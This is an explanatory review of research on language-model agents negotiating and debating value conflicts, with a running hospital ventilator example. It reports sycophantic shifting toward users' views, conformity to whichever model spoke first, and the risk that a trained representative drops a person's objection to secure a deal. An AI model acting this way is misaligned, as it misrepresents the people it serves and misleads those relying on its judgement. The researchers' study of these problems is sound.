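Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the 1,100 dilemmas that Anantaprayoon and colleagues used. About 30 percent are high-stakes professional decisions, 40 percent are conflicts between friends or relatives, and 30 percent are everyday questions, such as whether to confront a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas. Gemini also wrote 25 pairs of opposed outlooks. In one pair, one agent always wants the cheapest option and the other wants to spend heavily on quality.

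The model they trained was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The training repeats these steps:

1. The software picks a dilemma and a pair of outlooks. It gives one outlook to the model and the other to a frozen copy of it.
2. The model and its copy take turns to speak, for at most seven turns each. Their instructions are to stay true to their own outlook, take account of the other's, and advance a shared objective called collective agency.
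3. After each exchange, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judges whether both agents have accepted the same concrete plan. If they have, the talk ends.
4. The model writes up the plan, and GPT-4o-mini gives the text a score from 0 to 5 for how well it advances collective agency. If the agents reach no agreement within seven turns, the score is 0.
5. Once the software has eight dialogues for the same dilemma and outlooks, it adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely.

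Collective agency combines knowledge, benevolence, power (the ability to carry out one's intentions) and vitality (the ability to adapt and last). A plan scores 5 if it clearly strengthens all four and 1 if it reduces people's agency, for example by coercion. The scoring instructions favour plans that benefit everyone over compromises in which everyone loses a little.

The last step uses group relative policy optimization, which compares each dialogue with the others in its group. A dialogue's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In an invented example, eight dialogues about the ventilators score 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 0, so the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5.

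| Score | Dialogues | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| 0 (no agreement) | 1 | −3.5 | −2.33 |

The software then makes the wording of dialogues with positive advantages more likely and the wording of the others less likely. The failed dialogue has by far the largest effect. Every word in a dialogue gets the same advantage, so even a good argument becomes less likely if the dialogue fails. The update applies only to the dialogue, not to the final text that summarizes it, because the aim is to improve the negotiating.

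When all eight dialogues get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happened to about a quarter of the training dialogues. Only about 3 percent of dialogues failed, and their average advantage was −1.69.

### What improved

On dilemmas not used in training, the agreement rate rose from about 91 percent to 97 percent, so failures fell by about two thirds. The average number of turns each agent needed fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest score in each group of eight rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, much more than the highest score, which levelled off near 5. The training therefore mostly made bad dialogues rarer, which is useful because unreliability is one of the main objections to open talk.

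Anantaprayoon and colleagues then tested three models on 100 new dilemmas, each with a new pair of outlooks. They compared the original Qwen model, the negotiation-trained model, and a solo-trained model that had learned to pursue collective agency without negotiation. GPT-5.2, a stronger model from OpenAI, read two models' final texts and chose the one that resolved the conflict better. It judged each pair of texts in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pairs for which its two choices differed.

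| Comparison | First model's wins, greedy | First model's wins, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against original | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| Negotiation-trained against solo-trained | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| Solo-trained against original | 39.8% | 41.8% |

A model using greedy decoding always picks the most likely next word, while one using sampling picks with some randomness. The 57.1 percent figure is weak evidence because the standard deviation across three runs was almost 10 points. The 63.0 percent figure is stronger evidence, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

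The solo-trained model was trained on the same objective but became worse than the original at resolving conflicts, often producing proposals that fitted the objective but were impractical. When GPT-5.2 judged the same dilemmas for collective agency instead, the negotiation-trained and solo-trained models were about equal. Teaching a model a value, even a cooperative one, evidently does not teach it to settle disputes. Negotiation training also did little harm to the model's other abilities, changing its scores on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and science by about 2 points or less.

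It is less clear that negotiating caused the improvement. The solo-trained model practised on planning tasks, such as organising a family holiday or a home office, and scored its own answers. The negotiation-trained model practised on dilemmas much like those in the test, and an outside judge scored its answers. Either difference could explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would train a model alone on the same 1,100 dilemmas with the same judge. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the components separately, so any of the opposed outlooks, the dilemmas, the dialogue or the update method could be responsible.

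The scores used in training were also noisy. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the dialogues, it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini only 28 percent of the time, and the correlation between their scores was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that training needs only the ranking of dialogues, and that GPT-5.2's average score rose with each step in GPT-4o-mini's. But GPT-5.2's average was 3.42 for dialogues that GPT-4o-mini had scored 4 and 3.58 for those it had scored 5. Most of the training scores were in this range, so the model was often learning from differences that nearly disappeared in a stronger judge's scores. The win rates come from GPT-5.2, however, so the model did not just learn to produce dialogues that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

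### When agents agree too soon

In one of the test dilemmas, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which another person is in prison. One agent argues for protecting the client's confidentiality, and the other argues for justice for the prisoner. The negotiation-trained model proposes guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily, which it claims "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". GPT-5.2 preferred this to the other models' answers, which relied on anonymous disclosure, and called it realistic.

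The plan works only if the client agrees to confess. If the client refuses, the therapist must still choose between breaking confidentiality and leaving an innocent person in prison. The agents agreed on the part of the problem where their values do not conflict. An agent that cared about the prisoner would have had good reason to keep negotiating until the plan covered a refusal.

Several features of the training encourage this. The judge ends the talk once the main direction is settled, even if a better plan is available. In the ventilator dispute, U and P might quickly accept the lottery, which is worth 4 to each of them, and never discover rule W, which is worth 8 to U and 6 to P. The judge's instructions rule out agreements in which an agent gives in unwillingly, but a language model can give in politely and sound sincere.

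Failure also always scores 0, and an agreement can never score lower, so training would never reward E for refusing rule Y (worst-off first), even if E would do better by walking away. In an extreme case, seven of eight dialogues might fail while the eighth produced a coercive plan that scored 1. That plan would get an advantage of about 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Such groups must have been very rare in this experiment, because more than 90 percent of dialogues succeeded from the start. They would be more common among agents that regard each other's favourite options as forbidden.

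Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and their results show that speed is a poor measure of quality. With greedy decoding, the solo-trained model reached agreement in an average of 1.73 turns per agent, compared with 2.13 for the original model, but GPT-5.2 preferred the original's solutions about 60 percent of the time.

Agreement rates have the same problem. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested leading models on 160 commercial negotiations and concluded that they reach agreement easily but rarely reach a good one. Of Claude's agreements, 21.2 percent were close to Pareto efficient, compared with 14.5 percent of GPT-5.4's. Only about 8 percent of either model's agreements were both efficient and fairly balanced. Those negotiations had numerical payoffs, so the researchers could calculate the gains the agents had missed. In the dilemma experiment,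 nobody measured how well the plans served each agent's outlook, so we can't tell whether the plans were efficient or even individually rational.

Models may be too agreeable before any negotiation training begins. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that training chatbots on human ratings teaches them to hide disagreements about values, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them. They want a model to change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence or a neglected value, not because someone insists. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to shift towards the user's view and seldom gave a principled reason. The test involved assistants talking to users, but a negotiator with the same habit would do badly against a stubborn opponent.

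A different reward can make it worthwhile for an agent to refuse a deal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with the same group-relative method. They had found that existing models acting as buyers often accepted poor offers within a few turns, revealed their price limits or exceeded their budgets to get a deal. The reward is the share of the possible savings that the buyer gets. If the buyer has a budget of 50 dollars, the seller's cost is 30 and the agreed price is 35, the buyer saves 15 of a possible 20 dollars and scores 0.75. Walking away scores 0 and a deal above the budget scores less than 0, so the buyer should leave when the seller's cost is higher than its budget.

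The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which led to a period of deadlock. It then learned to persuade, and by the end it captured more of the savings than models over ten times its size. It learned to reach deals without a separate reward for agreement, because a deadlock earned it nothing.

Applying this to values would require two numbers that a price negotiation already provides: how well a plan serves each agent's outlook, and what each agent gets if the talks fail. The hospital could ask a judge to score each plan separately for U, P and E, and use the product of their gains as the reward. A plan that gave one agent no gain would then earn zero reward, so the agents would have no incentive to accept it. But the judge would need to understand each outlook well enough to score plans by it, and someone would still have to make the ethical judgement about the fallback.

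### How much the agents' values really differed

Both agents in the dilemma experiment had instructions to advance collective agency, so they shared a standard for judging proposals, like the jurors in List's example. They were also copies of the same model. U, P and E share no such standard, and U might reject collective agency as a measure of what matters. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to reconcile two emphases within a shared objective, but it is weaker evidence about agents that disagree on the objective.

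Many of the training outlooks are not ethical positions. In one pair, an agent wants the answer as a formal business memo and its opponent wants a friendly conversation. The pair with the lowest agreement rate, 82.5 percent, set a preference for a perfectly orderly plan against a preference for one with an element of chaos. Average scores hardly varied between pairs, from 4.36 to 4.88, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues conclude that their pairs do not create the strongest possible conflicts. They suggest using the positions of real, opposed stakeholders instead. The test dilemmas were better in this respect because their outlooks included direct moral conflicts like the therapist's.

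Other researchers have trained models on ethical outlooks without making them negotiate. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) added reasoning from utilitarian, duty-based and virtue ethics to 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, and rewarded a model for both deciding and reasoning as the assigned theory would. In *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution*, Reddy and Liu (2026) studied how written step-by-step reasoning helps a single model handle conflicting values. Negotiation training could start from models like An and Du's, which would probably hold to an outlook more firmly than a model given only a one-sentence instruction.

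The dilemma experiment still relies partly on a fixed turn order and a seven-turn limit. Training made agreement more likely within those rules, for one model on one set of dilemmas. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* rewards agents for valid moves as well as good deals, so training also teaches them to follow the rules. The reward for valid moves gives agents something to learn from early on, when successful negotiations are rare.

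### Training a model towards the Nash solution

Another approach is to train a model to produce the outcome of a bargaining formula. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) does this for two agents, without conversation. The system takes each agent's disagreement value, budget and priorities, and produces a score for each agent. The target is the Nash solution, the outcome with the highest product of the two agents' gains.

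The system is a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. It starts with random numbers and turns them into a plausible pair of scores over 10 to 15 steps. On its own it would imitate its training data, and Singh and colleagues argue that human negotiators often accept early deals that are far from efficient. So in the last part of the process, the software also calculates which small change would raise the product of gains while keeping both agents above their disagreement values, and moves the scores in that direction. Guiding the scores from the first step worked less well because the early estimates are mostly noise.

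Singh and colleagues tested the system on invented problems and on two collections of human negotiations. In CaSiNo, people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In Deal or No Deal, they divided books, hats and balls. The table gives the researchers' figures for the average product of gains, as a percentage of the highest possible product.

| Data | Without guidance | With guidance |
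|---|---|---|
| Invented problems | 24.29% | 99.45% |
| CaSiNo | 5.64% | 54.24% |
| Deal or No Deal | 67.47% | 88.67% |

With guidance, every pair of scores was individually rational. This was already true without guidance on both human datasets, so the only evidence that guidance prevented violations comes from the invented problems, where it raised the rate from 93.9 to 100 percent. Singh and colleagues also tuned the strength and timing of the guidance on the test data, so the results probably look better than they would on new problems.

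A more basic problem is that the software assumes which pairs of scores are possible. It keeps every pair inside a quarter circle of radius 1, whatever the agents are dividing. If two campers have identical priorities and their scores always add up to 1, the best equal split gives each of them 0.5. The best equal point on the quarter circle gives each about 0.71, which no division of the supplies could achieve. The reported results for the guided model imply that the highest product of the two scores was 0.5 on both human datasets, which matches the quarter circle's best point (0.71 × 0.71). The percentages for human data therefore seem to measure closeness to the best point on an assumed curve rather than to the best division of the actual items.

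Singh and colleagues prove that the scores become individually rational in finite time if the penalty for violations outweighs every other influence on them. They also prove that the scores then converge to the Nash solution if the model has learned the distribution of possible outcomes perfectly and the set of outcomes has a suitable convex shape.

Neither result guarantees the program's output. The proofs apply to a continuous process, whereas the program takes a few steps of limited size. The program also rescales each correction, so a larger penalty changes the correction's direction but cannot make it bigger. The 100 percent rate was measured in tests, as were the agreement rates for dialogue. A designer who wanted a guarantee could add a final check that rejects any pair of scores below the disagreement point, but the check would be of little use if no actual option delivered the scores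 it accepted.

The system also needs accurate disagreement values and priorities, so agents still have an incentive to misreport them. It would help little in the ventilator dispute. The hospital can calculate the products directly when there are only three known rules. If the set of rules were open-ended, U and P would learn what scores to aim for but would still have to find a rule that produced them.

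### Training agents to stand in for particular people

An agent with values may also have to speak for a real person, and its negotiating skill is of little use if it misrepresents them. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to represent people within a fixed procedure. Groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person wrote a critique of it, and the mediator revised the statement. The participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques. The procedure fixed the order of these steps, but the quality of the drafts depended on the mediator's training.

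Jarrett and colleagues trained two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques. Each model read the question, a person's opinion and the draft, and learned to predict the critique that person had written. The full dataset covered 1,662 discussions and 2,290 people. The test data contained only people and questions that had not appeared in training.

The researchers consider a representative good if the procedure leads to a result that is worth as much to the participants as it would have been if the person had taken part. P's representative could therefore phrase objections in its own words, provided that the final statement suited everyone as well as it would have with P taking part. This is a sensible standard for negotiation, where what an agent secures matters more than its style.

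When critiques from the trained models replaced one person's critique, or everyone's, the predicted level of agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, whereas it fell significantly with untrained models. The larger trained model did best. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger model's critique included that warning. The smaller trained model's critique sounded like a participant's but only expressed agreement with the draft, omitting the warning.

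The standard depends heavily on the mediator. Jarrett and colleagues observed that their mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed from the rest, and that replacing one person's critique made little difference to the final statement, whichever model wrote the replacement. Suppose E is the only agent that wants a lottery, and the mediator ignores views that only one agent holds. A representative that never mentioned the lottery would then count as a perfect substitute for E. Testing the same representative with several mediators, including one that gives weight to minority views, would make this failure easier to detect.

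The researchers also used another model to estimate people's agreement instead of asking them, which they acknowledge is a weakness. They intend the representatives to be used in simulations that help design better procedures, not to replace people in real decisions.

Their representatives each wrote a single critique and never had to bargain. An agent that negotiated for a real person would need to represent that person faithfully and know when to concede, and training for one could conflict with training for the other. If a model first learned to repeat E's objection to rationing by survival chances, and then scored 0 whenever that objection blocked a deal, it might learn to stop objecting.

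## Simulated discussions between agents given different ethics

Agents can also change their positions during a conversation, without further training. The hospital could let U, P and E discuss the ventilators for a few rounds and then ask each agent separately what it would do. No vote or formula would combine their answers, so any agreement would have to come from the agents.

Researchers have used language models to simulate discussions between agents given different ethics. They usually fix the number of rounds and what each agent sees before speaking. Whether the agents agree, and on what, depends on their training and instructions.

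### A debate over hospital patients

The experiment closest to the ventilator dispute is a simulation of hospital triage. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents divide scarce resources among eight patients, who differed in age, gender, race, wealth, citizenship, medical needs and chance of survival. In the sample case, the hospital had three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgical slots, 80 hours of nursing and limited supplies of two medicines.

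The first agent followed one of six ethical frameworks:

- Utilitarianism seeks the greatest total benefit.
- Egalitarianism tries to meet everyone's needs equally.
- Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.
- Rawlsian justice, after the philosopher John Rawls, seeks the best outcome for the worst-off person.
- Libertarianism respects individual entitlements.
- Care ethics attends to dependency and relationships.

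Software gave the agent its framework by searching philosophical texts, such as Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, and adding five relevant passages to the agent's instructions in each round.

Its partner was either a neutral agent with no assigned framework or a biased one. The biased agent was prompted to favour patients who were white, male, young, rich or citizens, even when others had greater medical need.

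In each of three rounds, both agents proposed a complete allocation and justified it, responding to each other's proposals. Each then submitted its own final allocation. With 50 groups of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of partner, there were 600 debates. The agents ran on two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

The researchers measured the share of each patient's needs that an allocation met. A patient who needed a bed, a ventilator and nursing but got only two scored 0.67. The worst-off score is the lowest score among the eight patients, so a Rawlsian agent should try to maximize it. The table shows the average worst-off scores of the final allocations. The published results do not include the libertarian agent.

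| First agent's framework | First agent, neutral partner | Neutral partner | First agent, biased partner | Biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

The Rawlsian agent scored 0.668 when paired with a neutral partner and 0.593 when paired with a biased one, which itself scored only 0.061. Chaki and colleagues attribute the drop to the Rawlsian agent's attempts to correct its partner. They conclude that fairness emerges as each agent challenges what the other has neglected, leading to a joint allocation that is fairer than either would have produced alone.

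### Whether the debate made the result fairer

The published scores do not support this conclusion, because each one is for a single agent's own final allocation. The experimental settings list a "joint final recommendation" after the third round, but no score is reported for it. If the hospital had to act after the Rawlsian debate, it would still need a rule for choosing between a plan that scores 0.593 and one that scores 0.061.

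The study also reports no average scores for first-round proposals or for agents working alone, so a reader can't tell whether three rounds of debate raised or lowered the scores. Its significance tests compare the two agents' final allocations with each other, so a significant result means that the agents still differed at the end.

In one debate that the paper prints in full, the agents' plans got worse. A utilitarian agent and a neutral partner quickly agreed on who should get the beds, the ventilator and the surgery. They then kept adding doses of one medicine without removing any, and finished with plans that used 50 and 53 units when the hospital had 45. The utilitarian agent's opening proposal was feasible and had a worst-off score of 0.50, while the paper reports 0.25 after the debate. Chaki and colleagues acknowledge this as a negative example, but their significance tests exclude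 any case where either agent's plan exceeded the supplies.

The evidence that the agents influenced each other is stronger. The biased agent always had the same prompt, yet its worst-off score ranged from 0.061 with a Rawlsian partner to 0.503 with a prioritarian one. In one debate with an egalitarian agent, it began by giving four patients nothing. By the third round it allowed one of them, who needed surgery, five units of medicine and five hours of nursing, but still no operation. In other debates it did not soften at all. The researchers describe the effect as mitigation rather than conversion, which fits these results better than their claim about emergent fairness.

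The scoring makes small concessions look larger than they are. A need counts as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so one hour of nursing scores the same as twenty. The sample case has enough ventilators and surgical slots for everyone who needs them, and the agents can divide nursing and medicine as finely as they like. The only unavoidable shortage is of intensive-care beds, which five patients need. An agent that gave everyone a little of everything else and assigned the beds well could reach a worst-off score of 0.75.

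This may help explain why agents often did poorly by their own standards. When each agent had a neutral partner, the Rawlsian agent had a lower worst-off score than the egalitarian, prioritarian and care-ethics agents. The utilitarian agent scored 5.17 on the utilitarian measure, which weights each patient's met needs by their chance of survival, while the prioritarian agent scored 5.54. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the underlying models lean towards prioritarian ethics whatever framework they are given. Alternatively, the prioritarian agent may have overlooked fewer needs, which raises the score on both measures.

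The agents' ethics may also have been less distinct than their labels suggest. For the third round of the utilitarian debate printed in the paper, the software chose passages using search terms such as "relational care" and "worst-off protection", which belong to rival theories.

Arrow's theorem is about rules for combining rankings, and this experiment had none. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the agents failed to agree, although the researchers claim it does. It doesn't prevent two agents from agreeing on an allocation, and in the paper's example with an egalitarian agent and a neutral partner, the two finished with almost identical plans. The biased agent held out in other debates because it was prompted to favour certain patients, so a different prompt might have removed the disagreement.

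### How speaking order affects moral verdicts

Agents can disagree about ethics even when they aren't assigned ethical frameworks, because different developers train their models differently. *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,000 everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and commenters decide who was at fault. The researchers chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most.

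The models could blame the author, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. They were instructed to prioritize finding the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to reach consensus. In the simultaneous format, two models gave verdicts and explanations without seeing each other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and tried again, for up to four rounds. In the turn-by-turn format, the second model saw the first one's answer before giving its own.

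When GPT and Claude answered simultaneously, they agreed at once on 66 percent of the disputes. GPT rarely changed its verdict after that, doing so in 3.1 percent of all its discussions with Claude and 0.6 percent of those with Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent of discussions, depending on their partner.

GPT and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 disputes. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of these discussions and GPT in 6. Only 290 of the discussions ended in agreement, so in at least 122 Gemini changed its verdict but still disagreed with GPT.

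GPT behaved very differently when the models took turns. If Claude spoke first, GPT agreed immediately in nearly 90 percent of disputes. If GPT spoke first, Claude agreed immediately in only about 40 percent, less often than when neither could see the other's answer. Gemini agreed about 90 percent of the time when it spoke second, whichever model went first.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the discussions to separate these tendencies. It accounts for each model's usual preferences and for the dispute, since some disputes push every model towards the same verdict. The table shows how much each of three kinds of exposure multiplied the odds that a model would choose a particular verdict.

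| Model | It chose that verdict last round | Another model chose it earlier in the same round | Another model chose it in a previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 8.68 | 1.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 5.21 | 1.01 |

Suppose each model would otherwise have a 20 percent chance of blaming both parties. If another model has just given that verdict in the same round, GPT's chance rises to about 68 percent, while Claude's rises only to about 21 percent. GPT was both the most conformist model, because it tended to adopt a verdict it saw before giving its own, and the most stubborn, because it tended to repeat its own verdict once it had given one.

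When three models took turns, nearly every discussion ended in consensus, but the verdict could depend on the speaking order. When GPT spoke first and Claude third, the models found the author not at fault in more than 70 percent of disputes. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

A fixed speaking order could affect the hospital's decision even though it looks neutral. With both agents' ethics unchanged, if P behaved like GPT, it might accept the lottery when it spoke after E, but defend "worst-off first" through every later round when it spoke first.

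When Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated the simultaneous discussions with a prompt that gave more weight to consensus, GPT changed its verdict about five times as often with Claude and eighteen times as often with Gemini. Agreement between GPT and Gemini rose from 82.6 to 92.7 percent, but Claude's agreement with each of the others rose by only 1 to 3 percentage points. In some cases, two models still disagreed because each switched to the other's position at the same time.

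The researchers ran each experiment only once, and they say that newer models that reason before answering have already outdated the ones they tested. The verdicts also differed from those in their earlier work with older models. The exact rates for GPT or Claude are therefore a poor guide to current versions, but the experiment shows that the format alone can change the result.

### When copies of one model discuss a dilemma

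In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found that copies of the same model behave differently in a group than they do alone, which suggests that agreement does not come only from bringing different opinions together. They tested six models on standard moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The groups talked for six rounds and were told to work towards a shared judgement, and each agent then reflected privately. The agents rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 7.

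The groups were more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of several others. The shift appeared in "personal" dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, such as by pushing one person to save five. Across the six models, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 in these dilemmas. Ratings did not change significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 shifted most, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

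Groups of people show a similar shift. Keshmirian and colleagues discuss one human study that attributes it to greater sensitivity to consequences. To look for causes in the models, they used questionnaires that separate several reasons for making a utilitarian choice. Five of the six models became more accepting of direct harm as a means to a good end. On questions where an action had the best outcome but broke a moral rule, GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to act. Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which a utilitarian would reject.

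Keshmirian and colleagues also suggest that some models became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but the evidence is unclear. They report a significant overall rise in impartiality in the text, but their table shows negative changes for five of the six models, three of them significant.

Shared training alone cannot explain the shift, because the same model gave the solo answers. Something about the group condition must have caused it, but that condition combined other agents' arguments, pressure to agree and six rounds of extra reflection. The study had no control in which one model reconsidered its own answer six times. The researchers analysed the conversations and found that features linked to utilitarian judgements in people, such as emotional language and a focus on harm, did not explain the change. They leave the role of conformity to future work and propose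 giving agents different starting positions.

A hospital that tested its agents only one at a time could miss a shift like this. If discussion made P more willing to sacrifice one patient for several others, the group could move towards U's position even if U had no better argument. But the copies in this experiment had no assigned ethics, and an agent with firm instructions might shift less.

### What changes when the agents vote

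In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), ten open models proposed laws for four problems raised by AI, including a self-driving car collision and the ownership of a symphony written by AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The agents had no assigned ethics. The experiment contrasts usefully with the others because a fixed voting rule turns the discussion into a decision.

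Hota and Jokinen compared groups of five copies of one model with groups of ten different models. In the mixed groups, agents voted for themselves between 3 and 44 percent of the time. In the groups of copies, Llama 2 agents voted for themselves 87 percent of the time and Qwen3 agents 74 percent. Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity makes agents less self-centred and their alliances less insular.

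The comparison mixes diversity with group size, though, because the groups of copies had five agents and the mixed groups had ten. Agents voting at random would choose themselves 20 percent of the time in a group of five and 10 percent in a group of ten. Another of the paper's measures, the share of possible voting links between agents that the votes fill, depends entirely on group size. It was 0.25 among copies and 0.11 in mixed groups, but five agents casting one vote each fill 5 of 20 possible links, and ten agents fill 10 of 90, whatever models they use. The first proposer's advantage is also hard to separate from group size. The first proposer's law won in 25 percent of runs with copies and 12 percent of mixed runs, not far from the 20 and 10 percent expected by chance.

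The points system also rewarded deadlock. An agent whose law won got 10 points, but if all the agents voted for themselves, each got 5. In a group of five, a decisive vote gives the agents an average of 2 points each. Frequent self-voting could therefore have been a sensible response to the rules rather than a sign of how copies of a model treat one another.

Some proposers won much more often than others. In 120 rounds with mixed groups, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 times and Llama 2 won 16, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 each won once. Another 30 rounds produced no winner. These results show which proposals attracted votes, but not whether their arguments changed anyone's mind. The researchers did not check whether the winning laws differed in substance from the others or were just better worded.

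The models also gave similar reasons. Justice and legality together accounted for most justifications in both kinds of group, while appeals to overall welfare made up less than 5 percent in most cases. Two language models classified the reasons, and a human check of a tenth of them found fairly good agreement. If ten models already favour the same reasons, they may support the same law without persuading one another.

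### Persuasion, conformity and shared training

Suppose E talks to U and then switches from the lottery to rule X, which saves the most lives. U's argument may have convinced E, or E may have copied U's choice, as GPT often did when it spoke second. Or E's underlying model may have favoured X because of its training, and returned to X as its instructions to favour a lottery lost influence. The transcript could look the same in all three cases, since a language model can write a good justification for any position it adopts.

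Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked for signs of persuasion in the values that the models cited. The overlap between these values rose by 30 to 60 percent when models that had disagreed reached consensus, compared with 6 to 17 percent when they failed to agree. Persuasion would produce this difference, but a model that copied another's verdict might also copy its reasons.

A mathematical model can help to separate the influence of other agents from that of an agent's own training. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, assume that each agent has a fixed internal belief, or anchor, that keeps pulling on its stated opinion. In each round, its confidence in an answer changes as follows:

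new confidence = old confidence + a × (neighbour's confidence − old confidence) + b × (anchor − old confidence)

The number a measures the neighbour's pull on the agent's confidence, and b measures the anchor's. Suppose an agent is 40 percent confident, its neighbour is 50 percent confident and its anchor is 90 percent. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the neighbour adds 2 points and the anchor adds 15, so the agent's confidence rises to 57 percent. Agents that only averaged their opinions could never go above 50 percent, the highest starting value, so a rise past 50 is a sign that something other than conformity is affecting their confidence.

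Pokharel and Dantu tested this on medical diagnosis, with three agents that each saw one neighbour's answers for five rounds. They estimated the anchors from two runs of a case and used them to predict a third. For Llama 3.1, the anchor model explained 44 percent of the variation in the third run, against about 5 percent for models without a hidden anchor. It did no better than those models for Qwen3 and much worse for gpt-oss-20b, so the method found clear evidence of an anchor only in Llama 3.1. It also cannot easily distinguish an anchor from a good argument that comes up in every run, and moral disputes have no agreed correct answer to check against.

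A more direct test would control what E sees before E makes its final private choice. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the results.

| What E sees | How often E switches from the lottery to X |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but it reconsiders for the same number of rounds | 10% |
| U's choice, without reasons | 25% |
| U's choice, with irrelevant reasons of similar length | 27% |
| U's choice, with U's real reasons | 45% |

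In this example, E switches 10 percent of the time without hearing from anyone, which suggests an effect of its training or the extra reflection. Seeing U's choice adds 15 points, which measures conformity. Irrelevant text adds only 2 more, so the further 18 points from U's real argument are evidence that reasons persuade E. Repeating the test with strong and weak arguments for each rule would show whether E responds to the quality of an argument or to any argument that sounds relevant.

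To study the effect of training more closely, researchers could build E on models from several developers and record what each model prefers before giving it ethical instructions. If E drifts towards different rules on different models, even when it reconsiders alone, the models' training is the likely cause. Researchers would have to repeat the test on newer models because the triage debates used models from 2024. GPT's results in the Reddit disputes also show that how readily a model seems to change its answer can depend on when it sees the other agent's answer.

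## Experiments that change the procedure and keep the agents

Changing only the speaking order in the Reddit disputes changed the models' verdicts. Other experiments keep the agents the same and change more of the rules, so they come closest to comparing learned negotiation directly with structured procedures. But their agents pursue private interests, answer factual questions or try to agree on a number. None of the experiments gives the agents opposed ethical outlooks, so the results apply to the ventilator dispute only where the same difficulty would arise there.

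### Free talk against an offer protocol

Albayaydh and Zhao, whose auction appeared in the opening section, also had pairs of agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. This tests interests rather than ethics. In the basic version, one agent values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, while the other values A at 1 and B at 2. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, their joint value is 400. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but yields only 300, an efficiency of 75 percent.

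The same two Llama models negotiated under three sets of rules:

- In free talk, the agents' instructions were to find a division they both accepted, within a limited number of messages.
- Under the offer protocol, they made alternating offers. Every message had to be a formal offer, an acceptance or an exit, in a fixed format.
- Under the checked protocol, software also inspected each message before delivery. It returned messages that broke a rule, such as an offer made after the deadline, and flagged offers that were worse for the sender than its last one.

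The protocol fixed the form and order of the messages, but how much each model asked for and when it conceded still depended on its training. Each model completed 30 trials under each set of rules.

| Model and rules | Deals reached | Efficiency, counting failures as 0 | Efficiency of deals | Standard deviation among deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free talk | 90% | 0.678 | 0.753 | 0.102 |
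| Llama 3.1 8B, offers | 100% | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checked offers | 100% | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout, free talk | 93.3% | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout, offers | 100% | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout, checked offers | 100% | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.058 |

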